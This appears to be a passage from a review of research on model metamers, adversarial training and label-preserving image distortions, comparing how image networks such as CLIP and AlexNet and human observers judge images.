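Human observers mostly could not recognize the metamers. For all ten standard networks tested, recognition fell with each successive layer and was near chance at the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. Five of these networks, apparently including a version of CLIP, were trained on larger image datasets. Results were similar for four encoders trained without labels and for networks trained to rely more on shape by using images with altered textures.

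These results don't separate the image changes an encoder is sensitive to from those it isn't as cleanly as the definitions suggest. With a standard encoder, faint changes to the starting noise can be enough to produce matching activity. A search from a different starting point might find metamers that people recognise. The unrecognisable metamers still show that matching the network's activity does not guarantee a picture people can identify.

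### How adversarial training changes metamers

Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise in every version Feather and colleagues tried, but training on random changes of the same size did not. Penalising roughness during the search also helped with a standard network, but less than adversarial training. Even for robust networks, people recognised metamers from late layers less often than real photographs.

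More robust networks did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31, which could have arisen by chance. In another comparison, two modified versions of AlexNet resisted perturbations about equally well, but people recognised far more of the metamers from the one that filtered out fine detail before reducing the resolution.

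Whether other networks recognised a metamer was a better predictor of whether people could. Other networks usually recognised the metamers that people could recognise, while those that looked like noise were often recognised only by the network that had produced them. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has some invariances specific to it, and that adversarial training removes some of them. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) generated metamers by matching several networks at once. When people could recognise the resulting metamers, other networks also recognised them well, even when the search had matched late layers.

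### Visible changes and human judgments of similarity

A network can also give an image the same label after the image has been heavily distorted. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes a search for changes of at least a given size that leave the label unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the attacked networks still gave the correct class with nearly full confidence when the change had a length of about 16, or typically 74 brightness steps per pixel value. A second network recognised only 48.5% of these images. A pilot with five people also found a gap between human and machine. For larger photographs, CLIP replaced human observers, which is weaker evidence because CLIP has blind spots of its own.

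These pictures only have to keep their label, which leaves the search much more freedom than having to match a whole layer, as metamers do. A detector that measured how far their embeddings lay from ordinary ones flagged all of them, so their embeddings were atypical even though they kept their label. Borji could evade this detector by designing the attack around it. Adversarial training did not make the attack less successful, though it does make metamers more recognisable.

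*Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) compares people with CLIP using visible changes. It asked people whether a generated scene was the same as one they had seen. When the generated scene was based on the places where that viewer had looked, people were more likely to answer "same" if CLIP gave the two scenes similar embeddings. When it was based on random places, CLIP similarity did not predict their answers. DreamSim, a similarity measure trained on human judgments, predicted answers more clearly than CLIP did.

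In *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026), 40 people classified blends of two animals, such as a duck and a rabbit, made by moving between them in CLIP's embedding space. People and classifiers placed the boundary between the two animals at different points, even though the blending was fully visible.
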